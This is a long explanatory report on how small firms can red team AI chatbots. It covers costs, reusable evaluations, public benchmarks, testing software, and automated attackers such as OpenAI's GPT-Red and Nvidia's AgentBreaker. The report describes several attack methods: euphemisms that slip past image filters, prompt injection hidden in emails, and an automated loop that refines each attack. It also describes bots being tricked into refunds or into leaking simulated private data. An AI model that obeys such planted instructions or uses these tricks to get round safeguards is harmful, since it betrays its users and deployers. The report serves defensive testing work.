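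Better models make the findings harder to judge. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge as models reason better in specialist subjects, and more effort to get past stronger safeguards. When OpenAI tested its o1 models, it asked scientists to assess biological experiments the models had designed. The shop will face a milder version of this problem if it moves to a newer model. Anyone can spot a clumsy answer about consumer rights, but it may take a lawyer to notice that a fluent answer citing the right law has the deadline wrong.

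Testers who know AI often lack knowledge of other relevant fields. Majumdar and colleagues cite research in which most of the employees who did red teaming had limited expertise in languages, law, history, ethics or culture. A large company can put a linguist, a lawyer and an engineer on the same team, but a small company's engineer may have to do all three jobs.

For some illegal content, the law prohibits the most direct test, whatever a firm's budget. In Britain, for example, even an attempt to produce sexual images of children can be a crime, according to Ofcom. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, suggests that firms instead check whether a model can produce both pornography and pictures of children and, if so, assume that it can combine them. This check requires no illegal images, but it can't show whether a safeguard against the combination works. A small firm without a lawyer may also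 struggle to tell which tests are lawful.

### What deployers cannot see or may not test

Deployers start with less information than the companies that built their models. Ofcom found that developers often don't share their red-teaming results, which makes it harder for a customer to judge whether a model is safe to buy. If the shop knew that its supplier had already tried hundreds of ways to make the model reveal private data, it could spend its few days of testing on refunds. Without the results, it may repeat the supplier's tests or wrongly assume that the supplier has covered a risk that nobody has tested.

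Published test results often leave out what a deployer would need to rely on them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large and medium-sized developers on what they disclose about their models. The companies tended to publish test results but often gave too little detail about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model that has already seen the questions may score well without being any safer.

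Products built in several layers add to the problem. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes HubSpot's Breeze, a service that lets businesses set up AI agents by filling in templates. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the OpenAI models that the service automatically selects. HubSpot had a security firm test the product but published neither the method nor the results. A small business using such a service is responsible for some of the safeguards but can see only part of the system they are meant to protect.

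Suppliers may also restrict the tests that a deployer can run. According to Ofcom, some developers forbid outsiders to red team their models, and testers who do so anyway risk a suspended account or legal action. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that rules against misuse can restrict testing even where the developer didn't intend it, since an honest test and a real attack may contain the same words. If the shop's account were suspended, it could lose its customer service in the middle of a working day.

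The cheapest precaution is to get the supplier's written permission first. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges developers to publish clear testing rules and promise not to retaliate against people who follow them. Such a promise would place little burden on the supplier, and a small organisation with one modest account lacks the leverage to negotiate its own.

### What OpenAI and Ofcom disagree about

Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI doubt that organisations with fewer resources can use external red teaming at scale, while Ofcom thinks most small firms can afford a useful form of red teaming. But Ahmad and colleagues mean campaigns like OpenAI's own, in which recruited experts get special access. Ofcom also counts one employee testing for a handful of harms, so much of what it considers affordable is not external red teaming.

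Such differences are common. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that most exercises share the same basic steps, from gathering critical thinkers to analysing the results. Both OpenAI's campaigns and an afternoon's work by one careful employee fit this description. Some practitioners who had done red teaming in other fields objected to calling prompting alone "red teaming".

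Majumdar and colleagues would exclude Ofcom's lone tester too, because they consider red teaming inherently a team exercise. But their version includes some work that a small firm can easily afford. They want people from across the company to question a system before anyone builds it, starting with whether it needs AI. The furniture shop's staff might conclude in an hour that the bot should collect refund requests and leave the decision to a person. That would remove a whole class of attacks that the shop would otherwise have to pay someone to test for.

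Neither OpenAI nor Ofcom offers much evidence about small firms. Ofcom bases its claim that a cheaper version can be "useful" on the method's flexibility, and it ends its paper by asking how far smaller services already use red teaming and what it would be reasonable to expect of them. OpenAI gives no figure for the cost of its campaigns. It remains unclear whether the cheaper version finds enough problems to be useful.

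### What a small exercise misses

The best evidence on this question comes from larger campaigns that gave each tester little time. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, most of them run by AI companies. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and those at live events completed only one task each. Two of the exercises that used experts ran for six or seven months before release.

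Testers with little time kept returning to whichever risk produced harmful replies most easily. Risks that took longer to trigger may have gone untested. The experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail, though their backgrounds also influenced what they looked for.

Lack of time may not be the only explanation. Part of this evidence comes from Anthropic's 2022 study, which paid workers by the piece and so rewarded them for repeating whatever worked. Salaried employees don't have that incentive, but they may have only a week to test a chatbot and a manager who is more impressed by a longer list of findings.

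Concentrating on the easiest harm to test leaves more uncertainty about the others, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one employee tests for 35 hours at three minutes an attempt, making 700 attempts. Spread evenly over five harms, that is 140 attempts each. If all 140 attempts at one harm fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. If the employee instead spends 500 attempts on the easiest harm and 50 on each of the others, that upper limit rises to about 6% for any of the other four where all 50 attempts fail. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and typical of real attacks, which is optimistic, so the true rates could be higher.

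The firm can prevent much of this by dividing the time in advance. The shop might allow one day for each harm and move on after three similar successes, because a fourth would add little. It can also list what it didn't test. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recommend that reports name the important risks testers knowingly left out. The list takes minutes to write, and it keeps colleagues from assuming that "no problems found" applies to the whole product.

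Careful scheduling can't make up for missing knowledge. An employee who spends a full day testing conversations about eating disorders but doesn't know the code words will still miss the conversations that depend on them. A week of testing also won't reveal much about attacks that take a skilled person several days to develop.

A small exercise can still find a good deal. All six exercises that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues studied, including those with hurried testers, revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. For the furniture shop, one afternoon may be enough to discover that the bot accepts any user's claim to be the manager. Ofcom's claim is therefore plausible for obvious faults in a simple product. It is much weaker for a small developer whose model could help with serious crimes, because the most important faults there take time and expertise to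 find.

### Who reports outside testing

The available surveys find little reporting of outside testing, which is consistent with cost keeping small firms from hiring testers, but they concentrate on prominent companies and products. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) documented 67 AI agents, 49 from companies and 18 from academic projects, and found very little public information about external safety evaluations. The systems with formal, publicly reported safety testing came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

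A year later, Staufer and colleagues looked at 30 agents in more detail. They found documentation of third-party testing for only three (Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex) and no information about it for 23. The other four fell into neither group.

The sample includes few poor companies, so it is weak evidence of a divide between rich and poor. To qualify, an agent needed a large audience, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several groups of leading AI companies. The study therefore can't show how often small firms publish anything about outside testing. Most of the developers that published nothing could probably have paid for some testing, which suggests that companies have reasons other than cost for not publishing.

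Wan and colleagues provide further evidence that disclosure does not depend simply on money. IBM came first in their index with 95 out of 100, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. Both are far smaller than Google, Amazon and Meta, which finished in the middle. AI21 Labs had raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how highly a company prioritises transparency, and note that companies which prepared their own reports did considerably better.

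These scores measure openness in general, and only a few of the 100 questions concern outside evaluation. A company could score well by describing its training data and energy use, even if it never hired a red team. Wan and colleagues report that only some of the 13 companies let third parties assess a model before release.

A company that has published nothing about external testing may still have commissioned a test and kept the report private, either because it described an unfixed fault or because the contract required secrecy. Staufer and colleagues used "none found" when they saw no public information and kept "none" for confirmed absence. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

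Companies that did no outside testing may have had reasons other than cost, such as relying on their supplier's tests, failing to find a qualified assessor or seeing no benefit in publishing a result that could only embarrass them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later reports, and added interviews for context. It attributes gaps in reporting to technical difficulties, organisational problems and incentives. Its subject is wider than red teaming and includes the environmental effects of data centres, but the same pressures could easily affect security tests.

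Customers may be one of those pressures. The three highest scorers in the transparency index all sell mainly to other businesses, which often ask for documents before they sign a contract. The furniture shop's customers are unlikely to ask who tested its chatbot. To find out how often cost is the obstacle, researchers would have to ask small firms whether they had considered outside testing, what price they were quoted and why they turned it down.

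## Turning human findings into reusable tests

When a campaign ends, the testers leave behind a large collection of prompts, many of which made the system fail. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI warn that external red teaming is expensive and say it is critical to turn its findings into reusable evaluations where possible. A reusable evaluation is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring method that a company can rerun on later versions of its system or on other models. Rerunning one is faster and cheaper than recruiting testers again, though OpenAI gives no figures for the saving. For a smaller organisation, the saving depends on how often it will rerun the test and how much of the testers' work a fixed set of prompts can replace.

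### From a tester's prompt to an automatic test

OpenAI turned human findings into reusable tests for DALL·E 3, an image generator it released in 2023 as part of ChatGPT. When a user typed a request, the language model GPT-4 either refused it or rewrote it as a more detailed prompt, from which DALL·E 3 drew the picture. The system could therefore fail to block a forbidden image at several points.

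Turning findings into tests starts with good records. OpenAI asks testers to write down the prompt, the reply, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasoning behind it. The reasoning later helps someone who wasn't there write a grading rule. DALL·E 3's testers found weaknesses in how the model handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes some of their tricks. They could ask for "red liquid" instead of blood, or hint at a famous person without giving the name. Asking for the style of a grainy security camera could make a picture of an invented event more believable.

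Someone then has to decide which replies break a policy, and sometimes write the policy first. When GPT-4o imitated its users' voices, OpenAI settled on a rule that the model should use only its preset voices. It could then build a test that detected any other voice. This kind of test doesn't suit every policy. Ahmad and colleagues point out that OpenAI may enforce a rule by monitoring accounts, in which case a single reply won't show whether the rule works.

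The next step is to turn a few dozen prompts into a few hundred. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI did this for DALL·E 3 by giving GPT-4 the red teamers' prompts as examples and having it write more. The system card instead lists early users and GPT-4 as the main sources of the prompts. Both accounts may be true, since GPT-4 could have based its prompts on the red teamers'.

The results show that synthetic prompts can miss failures that real requests expose. GPT-4 wrote 500 requests for pictures of public figures. An early version of the system produced a public figure in 2.5% of the images, and the launch version in none. OpenAI then tried 500 requests from early users, which it had picked because they were likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% of these still did so at launch. The real requests were less explicit than GPT-4's, which may have made them harder for the safeguards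 to detect.

A small firm can test each risk with fewer than 500 prompts. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singaporean government agency, suggests at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Suppose the furniture shop's testers found ten ways to get a bogus refund by claiming to be the manager. A language model could rewrite each one four times by adding spelling mistakes, changing the language, or replacing the manager with a courier or the owner. Someone should read the results, because rewriting a prompt can easily remove what made it work.

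The firm should also expect to discard many attempts. The mobile industry body GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi ran a public contest in 2026 to attack language models in African languages. Participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts, and about one in ten became a validated test, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. Paid experts would probably waste fewer attempts than contestants, but some of theirs will also be duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

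Another weakness of a set that contains only attacks is that a bot could get a perfect score by refusing every refund. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of safeguards against serious crimes, pairs each malicious prompt with a similar harmless one and reports how often models refuse the harmless ones. The shop could do the same by pairing each fraudster's prompt with one from a genuine customer with a broken table.

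### Building a grader and checking it

The grader decides which replies count as failures. It can be a simple rule, an AI model with written instructions, or a person. IMDA recommends rules where the right answer is objective, because they are cheap and always give the same result, but warns that they miss paraphrases and unusual spellings. AI graders handle free text better, but they can be inconsistent between runs and tend to favour long answers.

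OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 with a mix of automated checks and human review. In the public-figure test, one program checked whether an image contained a face, GPT-4 tried to identify the person, and people reviewed the faces GPT-4 had labelled. For other risks, a GPT-4 grader read the text passed to the image generator and checked that the language model had either refused the request or rewritten it sufficiently. Checking the text catches some failures before anyone has to generate or look at an image.

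Poor labels can ruin a grader. OpenAI had this problem with DALL·E 3's filter for sexual images, a product safeguard that had to make the same kind of judgement as a grader. OpenAI first labelled the training images by whether their prompts looked unsafe, but unsafe prompts often produced harmless pictures. It then relabelled the images with the help of a Microsoft image-checking service, after people had checked 1,024 images to choose the cut-off score. The original filter caught one of 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area. After the relabelling and several other improvements, it caught 50.

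Even a fairly accurate grader can give misleading results when failures are rare. In an invented example, a test produces 1,000 replies, of which ten are real failures. The grader catches nine of them and wrongly flags 2% of the good replies, or about 20, so most of the 29 failures it reports are false. If the next version of the bot has only five real failures, the count drops to about 24, which makes a halving of real failures look like a reduction of about a sixth. To correct for this, someone can read the 29 flagged replies in an hour, along with a sample of the others to look for missed failures.

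The furniture shop can avoid much of this trouble because any refund appears in the order records. A few lines of ordinary code can check those records after each test conversation, without an AI grader. The shop still needs a person or an AI model to judge how the bot answers a distressed customer. Deployers whose bots mostly take actions will often find grading easier than developers of general-purpose chatbots do, because those developers have to judge text.

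The last step is to run the set on every new version of the bot or its underlying model. IMDA advises repeating at least part of the set several times, since the same prompt can get different replies. The shop should also save every reply so that, if it corrects the grader, it can regrade old replies without paying to generate them again.

Fixed prompts can replace only part of a red-teaming campaign. They work best for failures that appear in a single reply, and they can't adapt to the model's replies as a human attacker does. OpenAI has tried to keep some of that adaptability in a newer test, which uses jailbreak strategies from its internal red teaming in multi-turn conversations. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI warns that the results are "directional rather than definitive" and that it is still changing the test. A small firm would find such a test much harder to build and grade than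 a list of single prompts.

### When a firm's own test pays for itself

Building an evaluation costs money at the start and saves money later. Let *H* be the cost of a human campaign, *s* the share of it that the evaluation replaces and *F* the cost of building the evaluation. Each release also brings a running cost, *R*, and an upkeep cost, *U*. The evaluation pays for itself once

> number of reuses > F ÷ (sH − R − U)

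The term in brackets is what the firm saves each time it uses the evaluation instead of the corresponding part of a new campaign. If it is zero or negative, the firm never recovers the cost of the evaluation.

In this example, *H* is Ofcom's estimate of 143 person-days for a first exercise on one harm, and the other figures are invented. Building the evaluation takes 60 person-days, and running and maintaining it takes 10 per release.

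| Share of the campaign replaced | Saving per reuse (person-days) | Reuses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.5 | 1 |
| 30% | 32.9 | 2 |
| 20% | 18.6 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 14 |
| 5% | −2.9 | Never |

The result depends heavily on the share replaced, which is also the hardest number to estimate. The share should be high when the firm mainly wants to keep a few well-known faults from coming back, and low when each campaign is meant to find new problems. A firm can estimate it after its second campaign by counting how many of that campaign's findings its existing tests would have caught.

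Using 143 person-days for *H* also often overstates the evaluation's value, because repeat campaigns usually take less work than the first. If a second campaign takes half as many person-days, the evaluation needs three reuses at a 50% share and 14 at a 20% share.

The formula also assumes that the firm would otherwise repeat the human campaign, which many small firms would not. For them, the evaluation belongs in the budget as an extra cost of 10 person-days per release. It may still be well worth the money, because it would show whether an update had brought back an old fault.

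The formula explains how OpenAI and IMDA can both be right, though their advice seems contradictory. OpenAI recommends evaluations as a way to get more out of expensive red teaming, while IMDA suggests red teaming as an alternative for organisations that can't afford to build a benchmark. OpenAI releases models often, so it can spread the building cost over many of them. A firm that updates its product once a year would need four years to recover the cost at a 20% share, and by then the product may have changed completely. It would do better to save its best 30 prompts in a spreadsheet and spend the rest of the money on testers.

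If 20 firms split the 60 person-days of work needed to build a test, each contributes three. A shared test will fit each firm's product less well, so suppose it replaces only 10% of a red-teaming campaign. A firm that built such a test alone would have to reuse it 14 times to recover the work, but a firm that shared the work would recover its three person-days on the first reuse. Each firm still has to run the test and interpret the results. If that takes more than about 14 person-days per release, the test takes more work than it saves, even for a firm that did none of the building.

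### Public tests and what they cover

Some shared tests already exist. One of the largest is AILuminate, which replaced an early MLCommons benchmark that had 43,000 prompts. Version 1.0 of its safety test covers 12 categories of hazard and has 24,000 prompts in each language. MLCommons makes half available for practice and keeps the other half secret for official tests. A system's grade depends on how many bad replies it gives compared with a reference system. "Good" means it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many as the reference system, and "Excellent" means that fewer than 0.1% of its replies are bad.

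A small firm can try AILuminate without paying for the prompts. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists a demonstration set of 1,200 prompts that is openly licensed and works with free graders. Firms can ask MLCommons for the full practice set of 12,000. To publish results under the MLCommons name, a firm has to arrange an official test with MLCommons. The firm still pays its supplier for the replies. If each prompt and reply together take 500 tokens, a run of 12,000 prompts uses 6 million tokens, which would cost $6 at a rate of $1 per million. An AI grader adds to that, but staff time will probably cost far more than either.

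AILuminate is designed for general-purpose chatbots and checks single replies for harmful content, so the furniture shop would learn little from it about refunds. But it could show whether the shop's own instructions had weakened the model's refusals. The shop can also consult the published grades for free when it chooses a supplier.

A companion jailbreak test measures how much worse a system does under attack. When MLCommons tried it on 39 models, all of them scored worse than on the ordinary safety test. That is a good reason not to rely on an ordinary safety grade if a product is likely to attract attackers. However, the jailbreak test is a draft, version 0.5, and covers only English. MLCommons considers the grader's error rate too high for high-stakes decisions, and it has withheld the names of the models.

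Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for large developers, launched another free source of results on 1 December. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker has 17 benchmarks, including 12 on business risks such as data protection that it built with the chipmaker Nvidia. One of the others measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The shop could compare models on that risk before letting its bot read customers' attachments. Gray Swan earns money from private evaluations, but says it pays for the public ones itself and has a policy on conflicts of interest.

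Existing tests often don't cover the language an organisation needs. AILuminate's safety test is available in English and French, and MLCommons lists Chinese as available in one place and as still in development in another. A shop with German customers would have to find another test or translate the prompts, and translation misses local risks.

AIM Intelligence (2026), which sells AI security products, built XL-SafetyBench to fill this gap. It contains 5,500 tests written for ten countries, including Germany. One Korean example involves fraud with *jeonse*, a large lump-sum deposit that tenants pay instead of monthly rent.

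A multilingual benchmark can have few prompts in a particular language. Swahili makes up a third of the African benchmark, or about 1,400 prompts, while Akan, a language of Ghana, makes up 3.2%, or about 135. Those 135 are spread over several kinds of harm, so only a handful may cover the one a firm cares about. Starting with them would still be better for an Akan-language service than starting with nothing, and its own staff could add more.

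No public test can cover risks that depend on a firm's own data, so IMDA does not recommend a general benchmark for data leaks or biased decisions. It describes CREX, a start-up that uses AI to estimate hotels' carbon emissions from their bills and invoices. One of CREX's worries was that someone might manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions. Only CREX or someone who knows its business can write a test for that.

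### Free software for running tests

Free software can lower the cost of building a test as well as running it. The best-known package is Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024 under a licence that allows commercial use. It sends prompts to a model, scores the replies and keeps detailed logs. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial, because some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. A small firm would save less work because it needs fewer features, though it would also have fewer engineers to build them.

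A companion library, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) came out on 23 November, and Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the library. Most tests need only half a gigabyte of memory and can run on an ordinary laptop, but some need 32 gigabytes. The library works with models from most large suppliers. Much of it measures skills such as coding and reasoning, so the furniture shop would learn little about safety from those tests. The shop would mainly use Inspect to run its own prompts, and it would need someone who can program in Python.

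Free software still takes time to maintain. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) lists 66 versions released between 3 January and 20 May, more than three a week. By November, Inspect Evals required version 0.3.285 or later. A small firm can stay on one version for months, but it should rerun an old test after each upgrade to check that any change in score comes from the bot and not the software.

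Singapore's Project Moonshot may suit a deployer better. It connects to a finished application, so it can test the model together with the shop's instructions and documents. Once a programmer has set it up, it can run the chosen tests automatically whenever the firm updates its product. IMDA designed the first batch of tests for applications that answer questions, which covers most of what the shop's bot does but not refunds. The software is free and can run AILuminate's safety test, among others. There is a general release and an older AI Verify Foundation toolkit, numbered 0.7.6, so a firm should check which version its instructions are for.

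Moonshot's local coverage was still limited when IMDA published its guidance in January 2026. Tests of harmful content for Singapore and South-East Asia and of factual knowledge about the region were in development. Until they are released, a firm in the region has to combine a test written for Western users with its own prompts.

### How tests lose their value

An evaluation is saturated when current models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. Two clear examples in the GPT-5.6 system card are a test of prompt injection through connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email, and HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions. OpenAI has a harder test of the same general kind for each. Scores in the table are out of 100, and higher is better.

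| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, connectors | 64.9 | 97.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Prompt injection, search and function calls | 42.3 | 56.8 | 69.7 | not given | 91.0 |
| HealthBench | 50.9 | 56.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| HealthBench Professional | 39.6 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 | 60.5 |

The connector test went from difficult to nearly solved in a single release. But GPT-5.4 still failed about 30% of the time against the stronger attacks in the search test, which a team using only the connector test would have missed. A test can also stop being useful while scores are well below 100, which is less obvious. HealthBench scores have stayed between 54 and 57 since GPT-5.2, and OpenAI believes that the test is approaching a "noise ceiling", where the remaining differences come largely from imperfect measurement.

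Saturation matters less to a deployer that only wants to know whether an update broke something. If the shop's bot has passed the same 40 refund tests for a year, a sudden failure on three of them is still useful to know about. But staff may start to treat the perfect score as proof that the bot is safe, even after attackers have moved on to other methods.

A test can also become saturated before it saves as much work as it took to build. In the invented example, an evaluation that replaces 20% of a campaign saves 18.6 person-days per reuse. If it becomes useless after three reuses, the firm has saved 55.8 person-days but spent 60 building it. Large public tests tend to last longer if they are hard enough at the start. When MLCommons published its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system had yet earned an "Excellent" grade on either the safety test or the jailbreak test.

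Test items can also leak into a model's training data. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI's head of policy, Max Fenkell, warns that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. For this reason, Scale kept the data private for a 600-question chemistry test it built with a US government centre. MLCommons also keeps half of its prompts private. The drawback for small firms is that they can't check whether the private questions resemble their own customers' requests.

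A firm's private test is less likely to leak to a model developer, though the firm should check whether its supplier may train on the prompts it sends. A more common problem is that the firm's own engineer sees the failed prompts and blocks those exact words. The bot then passes the test but still fails when a customer words the request differently. DALL·E 3's testers got round blocked words similarly, by asking for "red liquid". The shop can guard against this by hiding ten of its 50 prompts from whoever fixes the bot and using them only for the final check.

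Changes in policy make old scores hard to compare with new ones. OpenAI has merged its separate tests for hate and harassment, and it warns that its policies, graders and data change over time. To compare models fairly, it publishes results for recent versions of older models alongside those for the new one. If the shop extended its returns period from 30 to 60 days, some correct answers would become wrong, and someone would have to find and correct every affected test. That work is part of the upkeep cost in the formula. Ofcom considers benchmark prompts harder to update than a red team's list of attacks, and a shop that changes its terms every season may have out-of-date tests more often than not.

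Public tests may also shut down. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking that used 1,000 human-written prompts, has been out of service since January 2025. A firm that depends on a public test should keep a few tests of its own and, if the licence allows, a copy of the public test's prompts.

### Tests built from user traffic

When OpenAI's older tests of forbidden content became "relatively saturated", it added a set called Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built these from difficult conversations with real users, mostly ones that its existing models did not yet handle well, so the failure rates are much higher than in everyday use. OpenAI has a steady supply of such conversations because hundreds of millions of people use its products, and some of them will find whatever the current model gets wrong.

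OpenAI also uses ordinary conversations to predict how often a new model will fail. Before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a random sample of past conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write a new one. Software then labelled the new replies. OpenAI predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. When it tested the method on GPT-5.5, the predicted rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. It used only conversations from people who had let it use their data to improve its models.

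A small firm can't copy this for rare harms. The simulation predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. A firm would need roughly 185,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that size at the significance level OpenAI used. At 1,000 replies a month, the shop's bot would take about 15 years to produce that many. A small developer that lets customers download its model may be even worse off, because it never sees their conversations.

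Common faults can be collected from real conversations. If the shop's bot gets the returns policy wrong in 2% of its 1,000 monthly replies, it produces 20 failures a month, enough for a test set of 40 in two months. Someone has to read the conversations to find them, and should remove names and addresses before saving any. A shop that hasn't launched its bot yet can start with old emails and chats between customers and staff. These will show how customers, including dishonest ones, ask for refunds, but not the tricks people try only when they know they are talking to a machine.

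## How automated red teaming works and how it compares with people

Automated red teaming can supply the hostile messages that a shop's old emails lack. A company has an AI model write new attacks and change them based on how the target responds, rather than replaying a fixed list.

### The attack loop

Most automated red teaming repeats five steps. For the furniture shop, they might look like this:

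1. A member of staff sets a goal, such as getting the bot to refund an order that the customer has kept.
2. An attacker model writes a message meant to achieve the goal.
3. The target, here the private copy of the bot, replies and perhaps uses its refund function.
4. A grader decides how close the attack came to the goal.
5. The attacker model reads the reply and the grade, then writes a new message.

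The loop stops when an attack works or the attacker runs out of tries.

The number of tries has a large effect on the attack success rate. If a bot complies with 2% of hostile messages, a report that counts messages would give a rate of 2%. If the attacker gets 50 independent tries at each scenario and the report counts the scenarios in which at least one try succeeds, the rate is about 64%. A rate therefore means little unless the report also gives the number of tries.

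Revising an attack works better than starting over each time. In *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on problems where the attacker had to make a model break its instructions. One attacker wrote each attack independently, while the other could see the result of each attack before writing the next. With the same number of tries, the second attacker solved more problems, and its lead tended to grow as the number of tries rose.

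### From generated questions to planned assessments

Early automated red teaming skipped the last step. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write questions for a large DeepMind chatbot and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. The first model produced 500,000 questions from a one-line instruction. About 3.7% drew an offensive reply, which gave the researchers 18,444 failures without anyone writing a test by hand.

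The researchers then tried to make the questions more effective through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of whatever earns a reward. The reward rose with the classifier's estimate of how likely the chatbot's reply was to be offensive. In the most aggressive version, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% contained the same word, a repetitiveness much like that of the Anthropic crowdworkers who reused a template. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored some variety, and the questions were then about as difficult and varied as a set that paid human testers had written for an earlier study.

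In 2024 OpenAI researchers observed that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to invent new ones that failed. They used a more capable model to generate many separate goals, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car, and to check whether each attack had achieved its goal. They rewarded the attacker for variety as well as success, so it received a smaller reward for repeating one trick than for finding another.

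More recent systems also automate the planning. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent built by their employer, the security company Dreadnode. An operator explains in ordinary language what to test. The agent then chooses among more than 45 kinds of attack, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scoring methods, runs the attacks and writes up the findings. Previously, operators had to write code to connect these parts and rewrite it when an approach failed.

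Nvidia's AgentBreaker, which its researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in August, starts by finding out what the target is for and which tools it can use. It then looks for weaknesses, tries to exploit them and adapts after each failure. According to SC Media's *Open-source tool makes red teaming AI agents up to 125x cheaper* (2026), the scanner often stalled at the last stage, so the researchers added several attacker models and other models that recommend what to try next. This approach suits the furniture shop better than only looking for offensive text, because the shop's main worry is what the bot does with its refund function.

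### Training an attacker against its targets

Perez and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed chatbot, while OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, against targets that were learning to resist it. Most of GPT-Red's training concerned prompt injection.

Each round of training begins with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a user's email. The training program picks a place where an outsider could realistically plant text, such as the body of one message, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the target send simulated private data to a stranger. GPT-Red can try drafts on the target before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks then test whether the attack broke any rules, for example by using a format that the email tool could never produce. If it did, GPT-Red gets no reward for it.

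GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack is valid and the target carries out the harmful goal. The target earns its reward by ignoring the planted instructions and finishing the user's task, so it gains little by refusing everything. The program then adjusts both models and starts another round. As the targets learn to resist one approach, GPT-Red has to find another.

Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against only one model often settled on a narrow range of attacks. They got more variety by training it against many models with different strengths. In one experiment with nine targets, attacks that beat one model did not always beat the other eight, so deployers should be wary of testing their bot only with attacks found on a different model.

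An adaptive attacker can find weaknesses that a fixed test misses, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train the model. When it replayed a set of human attacks from a 2025 contest, none of them worked. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, about 3.8% of its attempts succeeded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, which points out that successes add up over hundreds or thousands of attempts. OpenAI tested the model without the additional safeguards that surround it in a finished product, so a real attacker should succeed less often.

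### Automated and manual attacks on the same challenges

The largest comparison between people who automated their attacks and people who typed them by hand comes from Crucible, a free practice site run by Dreadnode. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. A typical challenge was to make a language model reveal a secret it had been told to protect. The site checked each solution with a signed digital token, so the results did not depend on a grader's opinion.

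The study counts each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they used any automation and 47.6% of those in which they worked only by hand. They used automation in only 347 cases, about 5% of the total.

| Approach | Cases | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automated and manual | 187 | 63.1% |
| All cases with automation | 347 | 69.5% |
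| Manual only | about 6,300 (calculated here) | 47.6% |

Users chose their own method, so the gap of 22 percentage points does not measure how much automation would help a given tester. Half of the users made 18 attempts or fewer across the whole site, and 41% never solved anything. A visitor who typed three messages and left counts as a manual failure. Someone who writes a program has usually decided to keep going, and probably already knows more about security.

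Users' other choices may have made automation look less effective than it is. A user who could solve a challenge by hand in two minutes had no reason to write a program, so users mostly automated the harder challenges. Some may have tried automation only after failing by hand, which could explain why the mixed approach did worse than automation alone.

The researchers also had to infer who was using automation from the timing, number and content of the messages. Of the two AI models that helped them, one labelled 580 sessions as automated and the other labelled 881. Dreadnode sells automated red-teaming tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

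When manual users succeeded, their median solving time was 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues describe this as 5.2 times faster, though their medians give a ratio of nearly eight. They also report a manual solving time for one challenge that, according to their table, nobody solved manually. The general pattern is believable, since people had little reason to automate the easy challenges, but the exact ratios are unreliable.

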